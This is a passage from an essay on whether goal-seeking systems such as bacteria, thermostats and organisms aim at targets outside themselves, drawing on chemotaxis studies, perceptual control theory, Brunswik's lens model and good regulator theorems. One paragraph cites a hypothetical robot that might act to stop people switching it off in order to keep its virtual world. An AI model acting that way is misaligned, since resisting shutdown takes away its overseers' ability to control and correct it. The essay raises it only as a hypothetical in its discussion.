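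So the cells use the information they have efficiently, but they could gather much more. Attractant molecules reach a cell at random, which limits how accurately any sensor could measure the gradient. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) found that the cells fall well short of this limit, contrary to Howard Berg and Edward Purcell's 1977 argument that bacteria come close to it. In very shallow gradients the cells captured at most about 1 per cent of the information physically available. The share rose to about 10 per cent in the steepest gradient compared, but only because a perfect sensor gains less and less from extra steepness. Most of the loss comes from noise in the cell's own signalling. The motors seem to matter less. *Quantification of Information Flow by Dual Reporter System* (2025), which compared *E. coli* motors that respond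 to the same internal signal, suggests that they don't significantly limit the flow of information in weak gradients.

*Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026) reports that a simulated cell which used all the information in the arriving molecules climbed only a few times faster than *E. coli*. A later article, *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (Endres, 2026), argues that inefficient sensing needn't mean poor performance. Noise makes some runs too long and others too short, but in a shallow gradient these errors cancel and the average climbing speed stays the same. Larger cells such as slime moulds, by contrast, choose a direction to move in, so noise sends them the wrong way.

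The argument assumes that the noise is independent and the gradient is weak. The speed limit also restricts it, because cells already climb at 66 per cent of the maximum speed, which is proportional to the square root of the information. Extra noise could therefore destroy at most about 56 per cent of the information in those enzymes without slowing the cell down.

In *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation*, Das and ten Wolde (2026) considered both the information a cell gains by sensing and the information that flows from the sensor, through the cell's movement, to what the sensor meets next. They found that these two flows fully determine how well the cell navigates in shallow gradients. Their simulations of *E. coli* agreed with the predicted relation without any fitted parameters.

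A large flow of information doesn't show that a system is steering well, though. One of their models describes a cell trying to stay near a peak in concentration. With one of their example settings, the cell typically stays about 4.5 units from the peak. If we make the sensor drive the swimming four times as strongly, the feedback information rises more than sevenfold, but the cell overshoots and typically strays about 12.5 units from the peak.

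These studies support half of the defence. *E. coli* depends on information about its surroundings, but it doesn't steer them. In all these experiments and models, the cell changes its own position and the gradient stays the same. This fits Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition of a goal, a definite relation to something else, better than it fits Wentworth's requirement. The cell does remove sugar when it eats, but that is a side effect, and the cell would do just as well if somebody kept replacing the sugar. By contrast, a bird that hides seeds in autumn determines where they will be in winter, so its target is both outside it and months away.

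### Information that a system needs to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert proposed a measure that treats survival as a system's target and quantifies the information about its surroundings that the system needs to achieve it. One divides the world into a system and an environment, chooses a length of time, and calculates how well the system holds together at the end of it. One then repeats the calculation with some of the correlation between system and environment scrambled. The system's semantic information, or meaningful information, is the smallest amount of information that must stay unscrambled for the system to do as well as before.

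They measure how well a system holds together by its viability, which is the negative of its entropy. They chose this measure because only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of an organism's atoms are alive, so an organism whose state could be almost anything is almost certainly dead.

If we swap rocks between fields at random, they are no more likely to crumble within a year, so any correlation they had with their own fields did not help preserve them. Hurricanes are far more active, but moving one to another stretch of warm ocean makes little difference to it an hour later. A bird that remembers where it hid its food is more likely to die if we move it to a different forest.

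Kolchinsky and Wolpert also worked through a small model in which food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row. An agent in the middle place knows which one, so it has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information. The agent can eat anything within one place of itself, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in one of the middle three places. These have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, which gives 1.37 bits of meaningful information. Scrambling all 2.32 bits reduced the agent's viability by 22.1 bits, so each bit it knew prevented about 9.5 bits of disorder on average.

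This test excludes the ball. As calculated earlier, a settled ball's position carries 2 bits about which of four places the valley's bottom is in. If we randomly swap the balls among a large collection of such valleys, each will roll to its new bottom, and ten steps later the spread of positions across the collection will be the same as before, so none of the 2 bits was meaningful. A room with a thermostat scores zero for the same reason.

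The measure can also explain mistakes. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. Scrambling its information would help it, so the information has a negative value. McShea's theory couldn't explain why a bacterium that follows a gradient into poison has gone wrong, but on this measure it has gone wrong because it would have lasted longer without its information about the gradient.

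In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a simulated forager and measured viability by its expected lifetime. The forager moves at a constant speed, uses energy and dies when it runs out. It can detect food up to 4 units away and collect it within 1 unit. The researchers added random errors to the direction in which it sensed food, and simulated 10,000 lives at each of 200 noise levels.

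Small errors made almost no difference. The forager's lifetime fell sharply once the errors were large enough for it to miss food that it had detected, which happens when

sin(largest error) = collection distance ÷ detection distance

With distances of 1 and 4, the largest harmless error is 14.5 degrees to either side. Sensing a direction that precisely provides about 3.6 bits per detection, and more precision is nearly useless to the forager. In the simulations, foragers with good sensors lasted about 750 steps on average, 15 times as long as a full store of energy lasts without food. By the researchers' formula, at one of the speeds they used, a forager that starts half full and senses nothing lasts only 0.83 times as long as a full store. The threshold stayed the same when they changed the forager's speed or how it wandered between meals.

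That threshold depends only on geometry, so a robot with the same reach collecting loose bolts would have the same one. The information matters to the forager's survival only because the researchers made the forager die when its energy ran out. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that in their own measure, too, the scientist chooses what counts as viability. Low entropy is also an imperfect sign of life. A dead bird in a freezer has less entropy than a live one, and its entropy will stay low for years.

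The scientist also chooses the boundary and the length of time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that one could choose whichever boundary and length of time maximize semantic information, and that the more of it a system has, the more the system counts as an agent. A bacterium would then qualify because of its information about its surroundings, even though that information gets its value from helping the bacterium itself survive. A system that survived by internal regulation alone would still score zero. To include it, one would have to scramble the information passing between its parts, which they mention as a possible extension.

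### Self-maintenance as a requirement

Some philosophers and theoretical biologists think the external-target requirement is backwards. They hold that something is an agent only if its activity helps to keep it in existence. The idea goes back to Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who in the 1970s described a living cell as autopoietic, or self-producing, because its chemical reactions make the components, including the membrane, that allow the reactions to continue.

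A cell either produces itself or doesn't, so autopoiesis alone can't explain how things could be going badly for a cell that is still alive. Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed this out in 2005 and added a further condition, adaptivity, which requires a system to be able to detect when it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive, and to act before it reaches them. The homeostat doesn't meet this condition, because its switches move only after a magnet has passed its limit.

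*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for agency. The first is individuality: the system itself creates the distinction between itself and its surroundings, as a cell does by making its membrane. The second is asymmetry: the system actively changes how it interacts with its surroundings. A bacterium does this when it switches from running to tumbling, but a leaf blowing in the wind does not. The third is normativity: the system's actions can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from its own need to keep going. A thermostat set to 20 °C doesn't meet this condition, because its standard comes from its owner.

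These conditions put the goal inside the agent but still require the agent to interact with its surroundings. A cell maintains itself when it repairs its DNA, but the repair alone doesn't make the cell an agent, because it doesn't change how the cell interacts with its surroundings. The valley doesn't meet the conditions because it has no need to persist and does nothing to maintain itself.

Individuality might also answer the objection that boundaries depend on the observer, since a cell makes its own membrane whether or not anyone is looking. This works less well for a spider, which makes its web and starves without it, because we still have to decide whether the web is part of the spider or part of its surroundings.

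Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno used similar ideas to explain biological functions in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009). A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helps to maintain the body, which in turn maintains the heart. The heart also makes a thumping noise, but that isn't a function because the noise doesn't help to maintain the body. Mossio and his colleagues don't ascribe functions to a candle flame. It maintains itself by melting and vaporizing the wax that feeds it, but it has no distinct parts that contribute in different ways.

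Mossio and Leonardo Bich later argued that this circle gives an organism a goal of its own. The organism exists partly because of the effects of its activity, so the activity's purpose is to produce those effects. This answers Taylor's question of how to tell which of a system's end states is its goal. A cow will eventually die and cool to the temperature of the field, but that isn't its goal, because cooling does nothing to keep the cow in existence.

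As a result, the theory excludes almost everything that people have designed to pursue a goal. A chess program doesn't keep itself running by winning, and a torpedo destroys itself when it succeeds. Some organisms are also difficult for the theory, such as the Pacific salmon, which swims upriver, spawns and dies. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno replied in 2011 that parents and offspring belong to a larger self-maintaining system that lasts for generations. That covers the salmon, but only if the "self" in self-maintenance extends beyond any one fish. A firefighter who dies saving strangers surely acted for a purpose too, and that case would be harder to cover.

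### How far a goal reaches

Wentworth could accept that his requirement excludes organisms whose concerns are entirely internal, as he accepted that it excludes Soto's agent, which cares only about nearby things. It would exclude very few organisms, since nearly all need food. But his reason for accepting the exclusion of Soto's agent, that such an agent would mostly not affect him, isn't a good one, because a system can do a lot of damage without aiming at anything far away. For example, the bacteria that cause cholera can kill a person just by living and multiplying in the gut.

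The biologist Michael Levin treats distance as a matter of degree, so he doesn't have to exclude organisms or other self-maintaining systems. *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019) proposes comparing systems by the size, in space and time, of the largest goals they can work towards. A bacterium's goals extend to the chemicals around it and a few seconds or minutes ahead. A dog's might extend to the neighbourhood and the next few days, while a person can work towards something that will happen on another continent after they die. Only outcomes that a system works to bring about count, so a black hole doesn't score highly just because its gravity reaches across a galaxy.

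Levin is especially interested in how cells combine to pursue larger goals. If a salamander loses a leg, the cells at the stump multiply to form a new one and stop when it is complete. The leg is about a thousand times as long as one of its cells, so the target is inside the animal but extends far beyond any single cell that helps to reach it. Levin thinks that cells can do this because they exchange electrical and chemical signals, which join them into a larger self. He describes cancer as the reverse, in which a cell stops exchanging these signals with its neighbours, goes back to pursuing its own growth and treats the rest of the body as its surroundings.

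A cancer cell's goals are about as small as a bacterium's, yet the cell is clearly relevant to the patient. Wentworth could answer that a tumour influences its wider surroundings as a means to its goals, because it attracts new blood vessels to feed itself. That is true of many tumours, but if such means count, almost every organism counts as optimizing at a distance, including aysja's bacterium when it swims in search of food.

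Levin's scale doesn't always give a single ranking, because one goal can be larger in space but nearer in time than another. Someone who exercises to be healthy at eighty may have a goal forty years away but no larger than their own body, while someone reorganizing a warehouse this afternoon has a much larger goal that is only a few hours away. We also have to know what a system's goals are before we can place it on the scale.

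## Do goal-seeking systems control the world or their own perceptions?

We can't say whether a system's target lies outside it until we know what the target is, and even a thermostat's target is open to dispute. The more obvious candidate is the temperature of the room, which is outside the thermostat. The other is the reading of its own sensor. William Powers, an American engineer who began publishing his perceptual control theory in 1960, thought that organisms control their own perceptions, and by the same reasoning a thermostat controls its sensor reading. If so, a system could heat a house or drive a car across a continent and still have its target inside itself.

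### A warm sensor in a cold room

Powers (1993), in *The Dispute Over Control Theory*, drew a goal-seeking system and its environment as a loop, with a line separating the two. A quantity in the environment, such as air temperature, affects a sensor, which produces a perceptual signal inside the system. A comparator subtracts this signal from a reference signal, which represents the desired value. The difference drives an effector, such as a heater, which changes the quantity in the environment. "Perceptual" doesn't imply experience here, since the current from an electronic thermometer counts as a perceptual signal.

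The comparator receives only these two signals, so if something distorts the sensor, the loop brings the distorted signal to the reference value. Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 °C. For every degree by which the reading falls short, the heater keeps the room 99 degrees warmer than the air outdoors, so a shortfall of 0.2 degrees keeps it 19.8 degrees warmer. Someone then puts a lamp beside the sensor, which makes it read 5 degrees too high. Once the temperatures settle,

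reading = (outdoor temperature + lamp's effect + 99 × 20) ÷ 100

and the room's temperature is the reading minus the lamp's effect.

| Outdoor temperature (°C) | Lamp's effect on the sensor | Sensor reading (°C) | Room temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 19.80 | 19.80 |
| −10 | 0 | 19.70 | 19.70 |
| 0 | 5 | 19.85 | 14.85 |

The thermostat cancels 99 per cent of either disturbance's effect on the reading. Cold weather cools the room itself, so the thermostat keeps the room warm by keeping the reading up. The lamp warms the sensor directly, so the thermostat can keep the reading steady only by letting the room get almost five degrees colder.

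Powers accepted that control affects the world. In his diagram, the "controlled quantity" is in the environment, and in *Demo1*, a tutorial for teachers, Powers (1990) described control as bringing "some aspect of the outside world" to a specific state. But he denied that people control their actions, because disturbances vary and no single action always produces the required result. A driver keeping a car in its lane on a windy day turns the wheel by a different amount with every gust. As long as the driver can see properly, controlling the view of the lane also controls the position of the car.

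In the theory, as Richard Marken presents it in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, an organism's environment is everything outside its nervous system, including its muscles. The temperature of a cow's blood is therefore outside the system that controls it, but the nerve signal that represents the temperature is inside.

Engineers have built working machines on this principle. Johnson, Zhou and colleagues (2020) used it to balance a two-wheeled robot. Their controller performed about as well as a standard one and handled disturbances better. But a standard controller also needs sensors to measure the robot's lean, so the comparison doesn't show whether a balancing robot controls its lean or its measurement of that lean.

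### Powers's test

Powers proposed a test for finding which variable a system controls. An experimenter guesses a variable, works out how much a disturbance would change it if nothing opposed the change, and applies the disturbance. If the variable hardly moves because the system acts to hold it steady, the guess may be right. The experimenter then stops the system from sensing the variable. If the variable still stays steady, the system wasn't controlling it through that perception. A ball in a valley rolls back when someone pushes it, but it has no sensor to block, so we can't complete the test on it.

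The magazine *The Psychologist* describes tracking experiments that Powers published in 1978, in which participants controlled a cursor with a joystick. His theory predicts that what people see will have no reliable statistical relationship to what they do, which is surprising if we think of behaviour as a response to a stimulus.

Suppose, for example, that the cursor's position is the sum of the joystick's effect and a disturbance that participants can't see. The disturbance alone would typically move the cursor 10 mm. A skilled participant cancels the disturbance, leaving only an unrelated error of typically 1 mm. The joystick's correlation is then −0.995 with the invisible disturbance but only 0.10 with the visible cursor. If the participant had moved the joystick just as much but without regard to the disturbance, the cursor would typically have strayed by 14 mm rather than 1 mm, a difference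 large enough for the test to detect control easily.

Choosing the right variable is harder. In *Just Following Instructions*, a demonstration on the website Mindreadings, a person has to control the size of a disk shown with a second disk. The person seems to be controlling only the first disk's size until the second disk varies, which reveals that the person is controlling the relationship between the two. For example, someone who keeps the first disk at half the width of the second holds it at 40 mm when the second is 80 mm wide, but lets it grow to 50 mm when the second grows to 100 mm.

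An experimenter can misread the thermostat in the same way. If they disturb it only by opening windows, they will conclude that it controls the room's temperature, and they will discover the mistake only by warming the sensor. However, the disks don't show that the target is inside the person, because the ratio of their widths, like the widths themselves, is a fact about the screen.

### Distant objects and interchangeable cues

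Psychologists debated a similar question in the 1930s. They distinguished distal variables, such as the size of a tree, from proximal ones, such as the size of its image on the retina or the contraction of a muscle. Fritz Heider and Egon Brunswik emphasized that organisms can keep a stable relation to distal variables even when the proximal ones change.

Heider had earlier distinguished things from the media that carry their effects to us. Malle and Ickes (2000) give his example of a ticking watch, which makes the air vibrate and so affects the eardrum. We say we hear the watch, not the air. According to Wolf (2003), Brunswik credited Heider with laying the groundwork for the lens model, Brunswik's best-known idea.

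In the lens model, many cues spread out from a distant object, like light from a lamp, and the organism brings them together in a single response. Each cue may be unreliable, but one can substitute for another. Distance, for example, affects how much detail we can see in an object, how high it appears in our field of view and how much its two retinal images differ. People who close one eye lose the last of these cues but can still use the others. The second half of the model describes how an organism reaches one goal by many interchangeable movements.

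According to Wolf (2005), in *Brunswik's original lens model*, Brunswik measured a cue's ecological validity by its correlation with the distant variable, and an organism's achievement by the correlation between its response and that variable. He expected achievement to be high even when the correlations with individual cues were low.

Suppose a person judges some quantity of a distant object from nine cues, each equal to the true value plus an independent error with three times the variance of the value itself. Each cue then has a correlation of 0.5 with the true value. If the person responds with the average of all nine cues, the response has a correlation of 0.87 with the true value, but only 0.58 with any one cue. The response therefore follows the distant object more closely than it follows any one cue, even though the person knows about the object only through the cues.

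Extra sensors can protect the room from the lamp for the same reason. Suppose the thermostat has three sensors in different places and uses the middle reading. A lamp beside one sensor raises that reading by 5 degrees, but the middle reading still follows the room. If the thermostat used the average, the room would be about 1.7 degrees too cold. If each sensor independently has a one in ten chance of having a lamp beside it, the middle reading is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. The calculation is the same as for a signal sent along three lines at once. The extra sensors don't help if the sun shines on all three.

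Powers could accept all of this. The loop holds the middle of three readings at 20, and that reading is a signal inside the thermostat, so the target is still inside. Adding sensors makes the signal harder to change without changing the room, which brings controlling the signal closer to controlling the room.

### What Heider objected to on both sides

Heider (1939), in *Environmental Determinants in Psychological Theories*, criticized theories that describe behaviour only in proximal terms, as stimuli and muscle movements. B. F. Skinner counted how often rats pressed a lever, which they can do with indefinitely many different movements. He found regularities because he grouped the movements by their effect on the lever, which is outside the rat. Heider argued that a proximal theory can't explain such regularities if it brings in the lever without acknowledging it.

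But Heider also thought a purely distal theory was impossible, because it would mean perceiving without stimulating the senses and acting without contracting muscles. He thought Brunswik paid too little attention to how organisms reach distant objects. One of Heider's examples, from the psychologist Kurt Koffka, is a rat running towards food that an experimenter has just taken away. The rat keeps running as before until it is close enough to notice that the food is gone. So the food affects the rat's run only through what the rat has sensed or learned.

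To decide which description fits, Heider borrowed a test from another psychologist, Edwin Holt. Suppose a man walks past a window on his way to the theatre. To find out what he is really doing, we ask what we could remove without changing his course. He would take the same course without the window, but probably not without the theatre. Powers's test is similar, but he looks for a variable the person holds steady rather than something the person's course depends on.

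A ball can easily seem to have a distal goal too. The behaviourist A. P. Weiss suggested that we might as well say that every raindrop's purpose is to reach the sea, and that human behaviour is only a more complicated version of the same thing. Heider answered that this description works because of the gravitational field. At every point the field pushes the drop along a path towards the goal, so describing the drop by its goal is equivalent to describing it by the local forces. He hoped that Gestalt psychology, which explains perception by fields that settle into equilibrium, could unite the two descriptions for organisms as well. The comparison leaves out the rat's mistake, though. The rat is misled by a remembered meal, and nothing comparable comes between the drop and the force acting on it.

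### What would count as evidence?

Brunswik thought that experiments could decide whether "we 'see' the retina or the outside world". A child one metre tall at a distance of five metres and an adult two metres tall at ten metres have retinal images of the same size. Observers whose judgements follow the image would judge the two equally tall, while observers whose judgements follow the object would judge the adult twice as tall. People's judgements of familiar things at moderate distances mostly follow the object. *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (Brunswik, 1956) therefore treats perception as a way of stabilizing our grasp of our surroundings.

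This evidence counts against the view that people respond only to image size, but not against Powers's view, because a perceptual signal can combine image size with cues about distance. The evidence also concerns perception rather than control. An observer can judge the adult's height correctly without affecting it, much as a moth can meet the 1943 definition of a goal without affecting the lamp.

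We learn more by changing the reliability of a cue. Brunswik expected a well-adjusted organism to rely most on the most valid cues. If we make a good cue misleading and the organism gradually stops using it, its behaviour stays tied to the distant object. If it keeps using the cue indefinitely, as the thermostat does with its warm sensor, its behaviour is tied to the cue.

Suppose you heat a room with a stove and judge its temperature from a thermometer, but a friend has put a lamp beside the thermometer. Until you find out, you let the room get too cold, just as the thermostat does. Once you discover the lamp, you will move it if you want the room to be warm. If you only want the thermometer to read 20, you will leave the lamp there and might add a second one to save fuel.

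Powers could reply that when you move the lamp you are controlling some other perception, such as how warm the room feels. That may be true, and anything you do about the room depends on signals in your nervous system. But if the controlled perception could be any signal, the theory no longer predicts whether you will move the lamp. To make a prediction, it has to specify the perception in advance, and the best way to do that may be to define it as whichever signal you have reason to think reflects the room's temperature.

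### Four kinds of preference

In *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (2021), Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger sorted agents by what they have preferences about. In their model, the environment gives the agent an observation, the observation changes the agent's internal state, the internal state determines an action, and the action changes the environment. An agent could have preferences about any of these four. The requirement that an optimizer's target lie outside the optimizer depends on distinctions like these.

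| What the preferences are about | Example | Is the target outside the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | A robot that only wants to twitch | No |
| Observations | A game-playing program that values seeing a high score | Depends on where observation begins |
| Internal states | A robot that only wants inner peace | No |
| The environment | A machine that wants there to be as many paperclips as possible | Yes |

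Only targets in the outside world clearly meet the requirement that a target lie outside the optimizer. Observations are hard to classify because they lie on the boundary. A score on a screen is outside the program that reads it, but the signal from the camera may not be. Some agents also have more than one type of target. A person might value other people's welfare, which is outside them, and their own happiness, which is inside.

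In the earlier comparison of the thermostat's dial with the valley, the thermostat's target was outside the thermostat. Xu and Hubinger thought it was a stretch to say that a thermostat has preferences about its environment, because it responds only to the temperature of a tiny region around its sensor. They thought it would be as simple to say that its preferences are about its observations, or about its internal states, since each observation produces a different internal state. On either description, the thermostat fails the external-target requirement even though it heats a whole house.

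This makes the requirement that a target lie outside the optimizer a poor guide to how much a system will affect its surroundings. One of their examples is a robot that values only its observations and therefore wants to build a perfect virtual-reality environment for itself. To do that, it might need a building, a power supply and some way to stop people switching it off. Wentworth could count the robot as an optimizer at a distance by treating these means as targets, but then almost every organism would count too.

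An agent's behaviour seldom reveals whether it cares about the world or only about its own observations. Suppose Alice refuses to enter a perfect simulation of a better life. The natural explanation is that she cares about the real world. But she could also care only about her observations, and place a very low value on observing herself enter the simulation. Xu and Hubinger prefer the first explanation because it is simpler. They also found an exception, in which an agent's entire environment is one switch that it can flip or leave alone. If the agent always flips the switch, it can't be acting on a steady preference for one position.

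In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski distinguishes selection from control. Selection means trying many options and keeping the best, as a search program does. A controller, such as a guided missile, gets only one attempt and has to correct its course along the way. Demski judges a controller by how effective it is, not by what goes on inside it. But if a controller doesn't represent a goal, we have to supply one before we can measure how well it does. The thermostat beside the lamp does badly if we say its goal is a warm room, but almost perfectly if we say its goal is a reading of 20.

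Looking inside this thermostat wouldn't show whether it controls the room's temperature or its own reading. It contains one reading and one setting, and nothing in it represents the difference between the room's temperature and the reading. You can tell the two apart because you know that thermometers sometimes go wrong.

### Beliefs for every regulator

We might expect a system to need some knowledge of its surroundings even if its target is internal. In 1970, Conant and Ashby tried to prove a similar claim, that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates.

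Their proof uses the minimum-entropy standard described earlier. Suppose a regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B in the same state of the system, and A is at least as common as B overall. The regulator could lower the entropy by always producing A in that state. For example, if this changed the overall proportions from 60 per cent A and 40 per cent B to 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B, the entropy would fall from 0.97 bits to 0.88. The best regulators therefore produce only one outcome in each state, and the simplest of them uses only one response in each state. Its responses form a simplified copy of the system, in which states that receive the same response merge into one.

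This proof covers only the simplest of the best regulators, so it doesn't justify the word "every". It also assumes that the regulator knows the exact state of the system, as *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) points out. Animals and robots rarely know the exact state of the systems they regulate.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo and colleagues proved a theorem that does cover every regulator, by redefining what it means to have a model. They consider an agent and an environment that change in steps, without randomness. The agent's state x determines its action. The action and the environment's state y together determine the environment's next state and what the agent senses. What the agent senses and its current state then determine its next state.

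An observer then chooses a good set G, the pairs (x, y) that count as satisfactory. For a thermostat, G might contain every pair in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. For an animal, it might contain every pair in which the animal's own temperature is safe, whatever the weather. The agent is a good regulator if G has a non-empty subset R that the system never leaves once inside.

When the agent is in state x, the observer can now interpret it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x.

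A simple thermostat, which is not one of their examples, shows how this works. The room warms by one degree each minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree each minute when it is off. After each change, a sensor detects whether the room is at 20 °C or above. If it is, the thermostat turns the heater off. Otherwise, it turns the heater on. Suppose any temperature from 18 to 21 °C is good. The largest possible R then pairs "on" with 18, 19 and 20, and "off" with 19, 20 and 21. While the heater is on, we can therefore interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at 18, 19 or 20 °C.

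A person with that belief who ran the heater for a minute would expect 19, 20 or 21 °C. If the sensor then detected 20 or above, the person would rule out 19. The thermostat would switch to "off", which stands for 19, 20 or 21, so it would still include 19. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information in this way, as long as it never rules out anything that the evidence leaves possible.

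Their proof shows that every good regulator meets this condition. R pairs each environment state that the agent currently considers possible with the agent's present state. Since the system never leaves R, R also pairs the environment's next state with the agent's next state, so the agent's next belief includes the environment's next state. Since R lies inside G, everything the agent considers possible is satisfactory. The argument also works in reverse, so an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it this way.

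The observer has a good deal of freedom in choosing R. With a smaller R that pairs "on" only with 19 and "off" only with 20, the same thermostat counts as always certain of the temperature. Some interpretations are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief we attribute to it can never change, however complicated the room is. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each new clue, and expect many systems of interest to lie between the two.

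The ball in the valley also qualifies. In the earlier model, the lowest point can be in any of four places, one unit apart. Without the jolts, a ball within 0.4 units of the lowest point stays within that distance. Its position shows which of the four places the lowest point is in, so we can interpret the ball as believing that the lowest point is there. This belief is less trivial than the doorstop's because it differs from one valley to another, although no later evidence changes it.

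The theorem applies equally to internal and external targets, and the beliefs are about the environment in both cases. For example, a cow that shivered in hot weather would overheat, so a suitable R pairs shivering only with cold air. We can therefore interpret a shivering cow as believing that the air is cold, even though its target is the temperature of its own blood. So we can't justify the external-target requirement on the grounds that only a system with an external target can have beliefs about the world. But the theorem doesn't give us much reason to count self-regulating systems as optimizers either, since it also lets us attribute beliefs to doorstops and balls.

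An observer can also attribute a mistaken model to an agent. If we take the thermostat's goal to be a warm room, we can say its model leaves out the lamp and it falsely believes the room is warm. If we take its goal to be a reading of 20, we don't need to attribute any mistake to it. The thermostat behaves the same way under both interpretations.

Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the observer has to choose where the agent ends, what it is trying to do and how it is doing it. They suggest that studying every possible division and goal, or scoring them against each other, might avoid these choices. Biology might also favour one choice, if the good set consisted of all the states in which the system still exists. That would give a bacterium a goal of its own, but it wouldn't give a thermostat the goal of warming the room, because the thermostat still exists when the room is cold.
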